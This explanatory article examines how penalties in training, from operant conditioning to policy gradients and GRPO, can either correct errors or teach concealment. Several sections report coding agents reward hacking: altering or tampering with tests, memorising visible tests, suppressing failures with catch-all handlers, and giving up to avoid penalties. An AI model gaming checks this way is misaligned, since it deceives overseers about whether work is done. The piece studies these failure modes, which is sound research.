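# Punishment signals in learning systems: when penalties correct errors and when they teach concealment

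## Rewards, penalties and the parts that receive them

In the study of learning, a penalty is a signal that makes the behaviour it follows less likely. Experimenters penalise rats, parents penalise children, and engineers build penalties into the training of computer programs. They usually want to correct an error, but whether the penalty does so depends on what else the learner can do to make the penalties stop.

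A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs to repair software. Its trainers might run automatic tests on the work it submits and lower its score whenever a test fails. They want the agent to fix the fault, but it can also avoid the penalty by giving up and submitting nothing, or by changing the test so that it passes with the fault still there.

Coding agents cheat on tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave leading models programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and GPT-5, the best performer among them, cheated 54.0% of the time on one set, despite prompts written to discourage it. That figure comes from finished models, so it cannot show that penalties taught them to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists tampering with the machinery that runs the tests, and *SpecBench* (2026) describes agents that stored the visible tests in a lookup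 table instead of writing a working program. *FrogNano* (2026) counts a patch as cheating when it adds a catch-all error handler that suppresses the reported failure without fixing its cause, and it distinguishes this from ordinary failures such as running out of time. Researchers call such behavior reward hacking, and it is older than coding agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a boat in a racing game that circled for points and never finished the course.

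The general question is when a penalty leads a learner to correct its error and when it teaches the learner to do less or hide the error. Psychologists encountered this problem long before programmers did, and some of their vocabulary is useful here if applied carefully.

### Policies, evaluators and subsystems

A learning system is anything whose behaviour changes lastingly with experience, whether animal, person or program. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do in a given situation, usually a set of probabilities. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described MENACE, a learning machine made of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. It had one box for each position on the board, and each box held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made the move of that colour, so the number of beads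 of each colour in each box determined the machine's policy. After the game he added beads to the boxes he had used, or took some out, depending on the result.

MENACE's beads were its policy. Adding beads was a reward, a signal that makes the behaviour it follows more likely, and removing them was a penalty. The evaluator is whatever issues the rewards and penalties. For MENACE it was a man who knew the result of the game. For a modern program it may be a test suite, a trained grader, a person or another part of the same system.

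In machine learning, a positive score can act as a penalty. Many training methods compare each score with the learner's current average and make a behaviour less likely if it scores below that average. A score of 4 therefore penalises a learner that averages 7 but rewards one that averages 2.

When MENACE lost a game, the operator took beads from every box he had used, even if a single bad move had caused the loss. Each box was a subsystem, meaning a part whose behaviour changes in response to a signal it receives. Getting the signal to the part that caused the result is called credit assignment. Three kinds of subsystem matter here, and they differ in how separate the parts are.

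In a brain, the parts that receive reward signals are regions such as the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, send branching fibres into it. Much of their brief, burst-like activity reflects the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. One hypothesis is that the ventral (lower) part of the striatum learns to predict reward, the dorsal (upper) part learns to choose actions, and the predictions help evaluate the choices. This hypothesis is simplified, and neuroscientists still dispute what dopamine does in punishment.

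In a team of agents, each part is a whole program. One agent might write code and another review it, and both might receive the same score for the finished product. If each agent has its own policy, a penalty can change one agent without changing the other.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An engineer can score the reasoning and the answer separately, but the same weights, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour, produce both. A penalty on the reasoning therefore also changes the weights that produce the answers, whereas taking a bead from one matchbox left the next box untouched.

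### The psychologists' table

B. F. Skinner's study of how consequences shape behaviour started from Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect, under which animals tend to repeat behaviour that has satisfying consequences and drop behaviour that has unpleasant ones. This work led to a table of four categories, which are positive reinforcement, negative reinforcement, positive punishment and negative punishment. OpenStax's textbook chapter *6.3 Operant Conditioning* explains that "positive" means adding something and "negative" means taking something away, and that neither word means good or bad. "Reinforcement" means that the behaviour increases, and "punishment" means that it decreases.

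| | Reinforcement: the behaviour increases | Punishment: the behaviour decreases |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive: adding something** | A child gets a toy for cleaning his room, and cleans it more readily afterwards | A teacher scolds a student for texting in class, and the student texts less |
| **Negative: taking something away** | A car stops beeping once the driver fastens the seatbelt, and the driver buckles up more often | A parent removes a favourite toy after a child misbehaves, and the child misbehaves less |

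A consequence is classified by its effect on behaviour, whatever the punisher intended. OpenStax gives the example of a time-out, in which an adult removes a misbehaving child from an activity. If the child was enjoying the activity, this is negative punishment. If the child disliked it, the same time-out, given with the same intention, backfires because misbehaving got the child out of the activity.

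The table's entry for negative punishment is less certain than it looks. In the neuroscience study *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment*, an unpleasant puff of air clearly punished animals for acting, but withholding a reward was better explained as reinforcing inaction than as punishing action. If that holds more widely, an agent may give up because withholding rewards for poor attempts reinforces not trying instead of weakening the error.

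The table also doesn't show what a learner connects with the penalty. If a rat gets a shock for pressing a lever while a light is on, *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* points out that it may link the shock to the lever, to the light, or to pressing the lever under the light. A rat that has learned to link the shock to pressing under the light has no reason to stop pressing in the dark, but an experimenter who watches only with the light on would conclude that the punishment had fully worked.

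### Two meanings of negative reinforcement

Negative reinforcement strengthens a behavior by removing something unpleasant. Aspirin ends a headache, for example, so people take aspirin again. *22.1 Skinner's Experiments*, a section of Macmillan's psychology textbook, calls negative reinforcement "psychology's most misunderstood concept", and people usually mistake it for punishment. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* attributes much of the confusion to the word "negative", which suggests harm in ordinary use but here means only subtraction.

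Machine learning has since given "negative reinforcement" a second meaning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) divide the training signal for a language model into two parts. One raises the probability of responses that a checker scored as correct. The other, which they call negative sample reinforcement, lowers the probability of responses scored as wrong. A psychologist would call this second part punishment, because it reduces a behaviour. The sentence "negative reinforcement reduced the model's errors" therefore makes sense to an engineer but is a contradiction in Skinner's terminology. It is safest to use "negative reinforcement" only in the psychological sense and to call the engineers' procedure "negative sample reinforcement".

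The psychologists' version is the one that explains the altered test. In the example of the car that beeps, the beeping stops when the driver puts the belt on, but it also stops when he clips the buckle shut behind his back and sits on the strap. The silence reinforces both actions, though only wearing the belt would help in a crash.

Clipping the empty belt is a form of concealment, which is behaviour that makes a penalty less likely by changing what reaches the evaluator while the error remains. Concealment is negatively reinforced, in the strict sense that it becomes more likely because it removes or prevents the penalty. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* describes the general arrangement, in which an unpleasant outcome is likely only if the animal fails to make some response, and that response is reinforced. This applies whether the response corrects the error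 or hides it.

*Pathways to honesty*, a paper on lying among young people, proposes the same mechanism for families. When parents are harsh and rejecting, a lie can avert punishment or criticism, and repeated success could turn lying into a habit. The paper words this cautiously ("could be reinforced"), which is appropriate because harsh homes differ from warm ones in many other ways. The mechanism doesn't require a plan to deceive. The learner only has to conceal something at least once, perhaps by accident, without the evaluator noticing. A heavier penalty does not favour honest repair over concealment, because it increases the relief that follows either one.

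### Marks and corrections

A learner also can't work out from a penalty alone what to correct. If a teacher marks a page of long division "4 out of 10", the pupil learns that the work was poor, but not which line was wrong, what should have been there, or whether another method would have done worse. If the teacher instead strikes out the faulty line and writes in the right figures, the pupil can see what to change.

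A mark on a pupil's division exercise is an evaluative signal. It measures how good an action was but doesn't show which action would have been better. A corrected page is an instructive signal, an error signal that also gives the direction of the correction. Much of machine learning uses instructive signals, since in ordinary supervised learning every training example comes with its right answer. Reinforcement learning uses evaluative signals, so the learner has to search by trying something else, getting another mark and comparing the two. Nothing in the marks steers that search towards better division rather than, say, copying a neighbour's page.

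One event can supply both kinds of signal. When a test fails, the coding agent may see an error message showing the expected and actual output, which helps it while it is still working. The score that later changes its weights may still be a single number for the whole attempt, which is not a correction even if the error message was detailed.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

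A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one, so the same question can produce different responses. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has usually learned from a very large body of text, so its starting policy already produces sensible attempts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts that policy.

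Zhu and colleagues describe a simple version of the procedure, using 7,500 mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the model wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, for a total of 8,192. A checking program scored each response +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. An update then changed the weights slightly to make the correct responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The updated model wrote the responses for the next round. For tasks where no program can check the answer, a trained grader or a person can supply the scores instead.

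Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], where x is a problem, y is the response the model generates with those weights, r is the score, and E is the average over problems and responses. A response affects J(θ) only through its score. Each round of training uses thousands of these scores. Every token in a response receives the response's score, so a correct first step in a wrong solution gets −1 along with the mistake that made the solution wrong.

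Common algorithms then shift the scores so that they average zero across a batch. In a toy batch of eight attempts to repair one faulty program, seven fail honestly and score −1 each, while the eighth alters the test and scores +1. The average is −0.75, so the shift moves each honest failure to −0.25 and the altered test to +1.75. The update therefore pushes most strongly towards altering tests. The scores would be the same if the eighth attempt had been a genuine repair.

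## What a penalty changes in a learner's behaviour

In the toy batch of eight repair attempts, the attempt that altered the test ended with a score of +1.75 and each honest failure with −0.25. For each response, the training program calculates a small change to the weights that would make the response more probable, then multiplies that change by the score before applying it. A negative score reverses the change, making the response less probable.

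### The policy-gradient update

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model, with its present weights θ, gives response y to problem x. The average score on that problem is the sum, over every possible response, of π(y|x) times the score r(x, y). The score of a given response doesn't depend on the weights, so changing the weights can raise the average only by shifting probability from some responses to others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, a paper on training language models for mathematics, start from the standard rule for doing this, the policy gradient:

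∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which moving the weights raises a quantity fastest. The formula uses a logarithm because there are too many possible responses to add up. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average over responses the model writes. A few thousand samples then give a usable estimate.

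Chen and colleagues point out that r can be any function, even one whose gradient is unknown. The method therefore works with any evaluator, including one that an altered test can fool.

Only responses that the model writes receive a score, so a correct repair that it never produces cannot be rewarded directly. Penalties on other responses can still make the repair more likely, depending on where the probability they remove goes.

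### Why a penalty is a score below average

Trainers subtract a baseline, b, from each score, which changes the rule to E[(r − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]. The baseline is usually the learner's current average score. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update as long as b doesn't depend on which response the model wrote. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so pushing every response up by the same amount has no net effect.

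Suppose a coding agent either repairs a fault, which scores 9, or gives up, which scores 4, and does each half the time. The model gives each option a number called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Raising the log-probability of the chosen option raises its logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that other option's probability. Here, the chosen option's logit rises by ½ and the other falls by ½.

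An agent is equally likely to repair an error, which scores 9, or give up, which scores 4. Without a baseline, both scores are positive, so giving up becomes more likely each time the agent does it. Repairing has the higher score, so the average gradient on its logit is still positive, at ½ × 9 × ½ − ½ × 4 × ½ = 1.25. Subtracting a baseline of 6.5 changes the scores to +2.5 and −2.5, which penalises giving up, but the average gradient is still ½ × 2.5 × ½ + ½ × 2.5 × ½ = 1.25. The average effect is therefore the same whether the trainer punishes giving up or rewards it less than repairing.

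The baseline does affect learning in real training, which uses a limited number of samples. If the agent happens to give up on its first few attempts, then without a baseline each attempt makes giving up more likely, and the agent may rarely try a repair again. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour. A high baseline has the opposite effect and pushes the learner away from whatever it has just tried. Baselines are usually used to make the estimates less noisy, but the paper found that learning curves differed even between two baselines that gave equally noisy estimates. It also proved that, for one variant of the policy gradient, the least noisy baseline can leave the learner stuck on an inferior policy, while certain larger baselines guarantee that it finds the best one.

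*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this effect with the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of all other actions would shrink towards zero if the learner kept drawing the same action forever. Penalties slow that shrinkage, so both good and bad alternatives remain available.

### Scores compared within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to choose the baseline for language models. The model writes several responses to the same problem. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result, called the response's advantage, replaces r in the update.

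Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and the wrong one (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. In general, if a share p of the group is correct, a correct response gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

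| Correct responses in a group of four | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | none in the group |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |

The same mistake therefore draws a heavy penalty on a problem the model usually solves and a light one on a problem it usually fails. Some later versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the numbers but not their signs.

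When every response in a problem's group fails, every score equals the group's mean and the update is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems that are hardest for it. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happened when an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with sixteen responses per problem. All sixteen responses failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end.

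Feng and colleagues' remedy is to penalise a wrong answer more heavily the more probable it was under the model, so that wrong answers differ in score and an all-wrong group produces an update. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this beat ordinary GRPO for both models they tried, with most of the gain on the harder problems. Oddly, because they still normalise the adjusted scores within the group, the wrong answers the model gave the lowest probability score above the mean in an all-wrong group and become more likely. The method therefore rewards unusual wrong answers, in the hope that exploring them will lead to a right one.

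In the toy batch of eight, the formula gives the attempt that altered the test an advantage of √7, about +2.65, and each honest failure about −0.38. If the eighth attempt had also been an honest failure, the group would have produced no update. The first learning signal a model gets on a problem that is too hard for it may therefore come from a cheat.

### Where the freed probability goes

Whatever probability a penalised response loses, other responses must gain. Zhu and colleagues worked out which ones gain at the level of a single token. Suppose the model has written token y, to which it gave probability π_y, in a response that the checker then marked wrong. The update moves the logits in proportion to

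- −π_y(1 − π_y) for the token it wrote, and
- +π_y π_v for every other token v, where π_v is that token's probability.

For example, suppose a coding agent can respond to a failing test in three ways, and treat each as having its own logit. The agent has a 0.6 probability of taking a shortcut that the evaluator flags, a 0.3 probability of writing an honest solution and a 0.1 probability of taking a shortcut that the evaluator doesn't flag. If it takes the flagged shortcut and receives one penalty, that shortcut's logit changes by −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24, the honest solution's by +0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 and the unflagged shortcut's by +0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06.

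(Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability itself. With the logarithm, as in the policy gradient above, the shared factor of 0.6 drops out and the numbers are −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, in the same proportions.)

If the trainer applies the changes −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06 in full, the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. The honest solution takes roughly 86% of the freed probability, but only because the agent already preferred it to the unflagged shortcut by three to one. If those two starting probabilities were swapped, the same penalty would shift roughly 86% to the unflagged shortcut.

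By contrast, if the agent writes the honest solution and the evaluator rewards it, the logits of both shortcuts fall, including that of the shortcut the evaluator can't detect. The honest solution's logit changes by +0.21, the flagged shortcut's by −0.18 and the unflagged shortcut's by −0.03.

Later scores determine what happens next. If the honest solution and the unflagged shortcut both always pass the tests, they both score +1, and the honest solution keeps its lead. But suppose the problem is hard and an honest attempt passes only one time in four. Its average score is then −0.5, while the unflagged shortcut always scores +1 and the flagged one −1. From the probabilities 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11, an average policy-gradient update now raises the honest solution's logit by about 0.03 and the unflagged shortcut's by about 0.18. As the unflagged shortcut becomes more common, the agent's average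 score rises. Once that average rises above −0.5, honest attempts score below it and training starts to penalise them, even if nobody decided to punish honesty.

Under this formula, a single penalty moves the logit most when the penalised token had a probability of one half, and hardly at all when its probability was close to one. The change is proportional to 0.25 at a probability of one half, but only 0.0099 at 0.99. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because wrong answers are full of ordinary grammar that the model should keep. However, the same property also protects an ingrained shortcut. Under GRPO, if the agent takes the shortcut in every response of a group, all the scores are equal and the penalty has no effect.

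A penalty also favours the alternatives the model was already more likely to produce. Not every method that keeps a model's output varied does this. An entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability more evenly, pushes likely options down and unlikely ones up based only on how likely they are. In the three-response example it would move the logits in proportion to −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14, so the unflagged shortcut would get the largest increase.

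In real models, all responses share the same weights, so a penalty on a wrong answer can also lower the probability of correct answers that resemble it.

### Training on wrong answers alone

If a penalty shifts probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model, then penalties alone should improve a model whose likely alternatives are often right. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection. One version of each model learned only from correct responses (positive sample reinforcement) and another only from wrong ones (negative sample reinforcement). The rest learned from both, through GRPO or through PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the score and uses the prediction as the baseline.

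The experimenters had to switch off score normalisation for the versions trained on only one kind of response. If every score in a batch is −1, the mean is also −1, so subtracting it would have reduced every score to zero and left nothing to learn from.

They measured the results by Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is. Pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether the model can reach the answer at all. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder American school competition:

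| Training signal | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The model that never trained on a correct answer came within a point of the fully trained ones on MATH at the first attempt, and it beat them at 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone raised the model's first-attempt accuracy but made its answers less varied, so it did worse than the untrained model when given many attempts. The AIME figures for 256 attempts deserve some caution because the competition has only thirty problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 46.7 is two problems.

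The untrained model's score explains much of this. Given 256 attempts per problem, it already solved 96.9% of the MATH problems. It could already produce correct answers, and penalties made wrong ones less likely. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the penalties refine existing knowledge and don't introduce new behaviour.

Qwen3-4B allowed a sharper test because it has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length and does very well. The experimenters trained it with that mode off, so they knew the model already had the ability to do better. Penalties alone brought first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the thinking mode's 94.5%, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Rewards alone failed to improve the model and made it clearly worse at some settings. They strengthened the way it already tended to answer with the mode off, which wasn't its best way of answering.

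Other researchers have found the result harder to reproduce. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split on three models with different training problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either signal alone helped, but less than both together. For a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, either signal alone harmed it. The third, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress under penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that each penalty moves probability away from likely tokens, and if nothing moves it back towards good ones, it keeps spreading to irrelevant ones.

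Zhu and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem, in which their penalty-only models declined after some hundreds of updates. When they kept the rewards but gave them a tenth of the weight, the decline didn't appear. The model matched the best first-attempt score on MATH and kept nearly all of its range, solving 96.7% of problems when given 256 attempts. Tang and colleagues also got their best results when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

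Chen and colleagues measured how much penalties add to rewards by training a 32-billion-parameter model either on correct answers only or on both correct and wrong answers. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 29.6% to 52.8% with correct answers only and to 59.2% with both. They attribute about 80% of the total gain to correct answers and the rest to wrong ones. They also found that penalising wrong answers too aggressively reduced performance.

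This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues better than it first appears to. Raising the probability of right answers lowers that of wrong ones, and vice versa, so rewards and penalties have many of the same effects. A penalty can so be nearly sufficient alone and still add little when rewards are already present.

All of these experiments used mathematics problems with a known final answer, so wrong answers could be identified reliably. A model has few ways to get a good mark on such problems without solving them, but guessing is one. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on correct responses only, it stopped reasoning step by step and learned to guess the answer. The checker assessed only the final answer, so it could not mark a response down for guessing.

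### Step costs and the option to quit

So far each response has received one score at the end. In many tasks, the learner receives rewards and penalties at every step and can influence how long an episode (a single attempt from start to finish) lasts. Whether the rewards are positive or negative then affects the learner's behaviour, and subtracting a baseline doesn't remove that effect.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and receives 5 points at a goal ten steps away, so reaching the goal yields −10 + 5 = −5. If the agent can also end the episode in a single step, quitting yields −1 and is the best policy. The designer presumably meant the step penalty as an incentive to hurry, and it does work as one, but quitting stops the penalties sooner than reaching the goal does.

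Adding 1 to the reward for every step removes the step penalty of 1. Reaching the goal then yields +5 and quitting yields 0, so the best policy is to go to the goal. With a penalty of c per step, reaching the goal in 10 steps yields 5 − 10c and quitting in one step yields −c, so the agent should quit whenever c exceeds 5/9. If the designer instead rewards each step with a point, the agent does best to wander and put off the goal for as long as it can.

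An offset, a constant added to the reward at every step, favours some choices over others when the agent controls how long an episode lasts, because it adds up to more in a long episode than in a short one. If every episode lasts exactly ten steps, adding 1 to each step adds 10 to every possible outcome, so no choice gains an advantage. A baseline also favours no choice, because it subtracts the same amount whichever response the learner chose.

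Coding agents can also submit nothing. A trainer who penalizes each command to discourage waste makes this option relatively more attractive. If an attempt will probably score below zero, a zero is the better result, so scoring rules for "I don't know" have to set the score for abstaining relative to the score for a wrong answer.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add small rewards and penalties during a task because a single score at the end gives the learner little information. This practice, called reward shaping, can lead a learner to prolong the task instead of quitting. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that they rewarded for riding towards a goal but didn't punish for riding away from it. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it turned towards the goal.

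Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), on a 1999 paper of the same name, give the example of an agent on a short track. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now yields +2 and a step back −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and because it can repeat this forever, it can collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

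The fix is to take the bonus away again when the agent goes back. In the 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in a general form. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be thought of as height on a hill with the goal near the top. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

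F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. On Klassen's track γ is 1, and the states have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still yields +2, but a step back now yields −4. The round trip therefore yields a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

This works on any path because the extra rewards cancel. Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for a path of T steps as γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The agent's choices don't affect the first state, and the term for the last state shrinks to zero if the episode goes on indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy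 remains best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other extra reward that depends on moves between states can make an inferior policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. The only other adjustment that is safe for every task is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that adding a constant to every step is a special case of the formula. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), the formula adds c at each step. The cancellation is harmless only if all possible endings have the same potential, which designers usually set to zero. This is why adding a constant reversed the best choice in the example of the quitting agent. An agent that quits and stops receiving c has reached an ending with a potential of zero, not −c/(1 − γ).

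The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original rewards stays best, even if that policy is to give up. The quitting agent illustrates this limit. If the potential of each state is minus the number of steps still to go, and zero at both endings, both courses of action gain 10 points. Reaching the goal then yields +5 and quitting yields +9, so quitting is still best by 4 points, as before.

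Shaping can still make learning much faster, as Ng and colleagues found in simple grid worlds. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Some learners estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Wiewiora proved that giving such a learner shaping rewards has the same effect on its updates as adding the potential to its estimates before training. Shaping changes what the learner tries early on but not how the finished policies rank. The classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) observes that in current systems both the learner and the guidance change during training, and that researchers haven't settled how fast the guidance can change before learning becomes unstable.

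Unlike shaping, a penalty for cheating is meant to change which policy is best, so the agent must not be able to earn it back. Suppose a trainer sets the shaping potential to minus the number of failing tests. A coding agent that breaks a test loses a point and regains it when the test passes again, whether it fixed the code or rewrote the test. If the final score also comes from the tests, the two are equally good under the original rewards, and shaping keeps them equal. If there is also a penalty for each command, rewriting the test scores higher, since it usually takes fewer commands.

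The policy gradient doesn't distinguish an honest solution from an unflagged shortcut either. If we swapped those two labels in the three-response example but kept the probabilities and scores, every number in the calculation would stay the same. We can use the calculation to predict how much probability each alternative will gain, given what the model already tends to do and how the evaluator scores it, but we have to look at the work to establish whether the alternative that gains is a correction.

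## Which part of the system gets the blame

A program that loses a game of chess has made dozens of moves, each based on many smaller calculations. In 1961 Marvin Minsky asked how a learning program could divide credit for the final result among all those decisions, and he called this the credit-assignment problem. The same problem arises when assigning blame for a loss.

One simple method is to give every decision an equal share of the credit or blame. Minsky accepted that this works when the decisions hardly depend on one another, but he also described a case where it failed. Richard Friedberg's program was meant to learn to write 64-instruction programs for tiny tasks, such as combining two bits. After each success, it made every instruction in the successful program more likely to appear again in the same place. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times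 longer than pure chance. An instruction is only useful alongside the right neighbours, so crediting instructions one at a time made little sense.

A program that loses a game faces two credit assignment problems, finding which move lost the game and finding which of its components was responsible for that move. Arthur Samuel's draughts program eased the first problem by producing an error signal at every move. It compared its quick estimate of a position with the estimate it got by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference without waiting for the game to end.

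### A direction for each weight, or one score for all

The second problem remained, because Samuel's quick estimate was a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. Suppose mobility is 3, centre control is −1 and both weights are 1, so the estimate is 2. Looking ahead gives 5, so the estimate was too low by 3. To raise it, the mobility weight should go up and the centre weight, whose feature is negative, should go down. Each change should be proportional to the error times the size of the feature's value, which is 3 × 3 = 9 for mobility and 3 × 1 = 3 for centre control.

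Backpropagation does this calculation for networks with many layers. It works backwards from the error to find which way to move each weight and how strongly, so every weight gets its own instructive signal.

If the program had broadcast only the number −3 to both weights, that would not have been enough to determine whether either should go up or down. Finding out would have meant varying each weight a little and checking whether later scores improved, while the other weight was varying too. This gets much harder as the number of parts grows. Suppose each of 100 agents chooses either a good action, which adds 1 to the team's score, or a bad one, which subtracts 1. If the other 99 choose at random, the score varies with a standard deviation of about 10, while one agent's choice changes it by only 2. That agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the difference in average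 score was two standard errors from zero.

Backpropagation requires every calculation between a weight and the error to be smooth, and running a test suite is not a smooth calculation. The policy gradient therefore uses backpropagation to compute a change for each weight, and multiplies all the changes by a single score. In a team of agents, written messages also prevent backpropagation from one agent to another.

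### Difference rewards

If a team can't trace an error back through its members, it can still ask what the score would have been without each of them. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied rewards of this kind. Write G for the team's score. The difference reward for agent i is

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

The general version is called the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises D_i raises the team's score by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents. In the example with 100 agents, it removes all the noise, and one try of each action is enough.

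Three agents are scored on the number of sites they cover between them. A and B are both on site 1, C is on site 2, and site 3 is empty. Under a shared reward, each agent receives 2. The table shows the difference rewards for this arrangement and for some that could follow it.

| Arrangement | Team score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B on site 1, C on site 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A moves to site 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
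| A and B both move to site 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B both move to site 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A goes home | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B both go home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A can learn from its zero that it added nothing, given where B was. It couldn't have learned this from the shared reward of 2. But A can't learn from the zero that site 1 is worth covering, because B also gets a zero there, even though the team would lose a point if both left for home. The zeros also don't show which agent should move or that site 3 is free. If both agents respond to the zero in the same way, they may end up together somewhere else.

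A also gets zero for going home. Difference rewards therefore treat wasted work and no work alike, and if moving reduces its reward even slightly, A does better at home until it happens to find site 3. An agent that harms the team gets a negative reward and can always raise it to zero by doing nothing.

Still, difference rewards are a large improvement on giving every agent the team's score. Wolpert and Tumer had earlier tested them on a problem in which each player picks a night to visit a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. With difference rewards, the players' total enjoyment could be orders of magnitude higher than with a shared reward. They also found that comparing an agent with its own average action usually works better than comparing it with its absence. They liken shared rewards, which fail in large groups, to stock options, which work better in small companies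 because employees of a large one can hardly see their own work affect the share price.

### Managers and sub-managers

Another way to protect a part from blame for other parts' mistakes is to give it a narrower target. Dayan and Hinton did this in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) with a learner that had to find a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, kept dividing each part the same way, and assigned a manager to every region at every level. A manager can order the sub-manager below it to move to a neighbouring region or to search within the current one, but only the lowest level actually moves.

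A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, even when the order was wrong. The sub-manager gets no reward if it disobeys, even if it happens to reach the manager's own goal. Dayan and Hinton call this reward hiding.

Suppose the goal lies to the north and a manager orders a move south. The sub-manager finds a good route south and gets its reward, while the manager gets the penalty for the order. If the two shared the penalty, the sub-manager would become less likely to use a route it had correctly found. Reward hiding prevents this, so the sub-manager keeps a skill it may need when the goal moves. Low-level managers can become quite competent before the system has reached the goal even once.

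Managers get some protection too, because they update their estimates only when every level below them did as ordered. Otherwise, a manager might rate a good order poorly because a sub-manager disobeyed it.

In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal learner was slower than an ordinary one at first but much faster later. The same happened after the experimenters moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either learner and ask readers to interpret the comparison with care.

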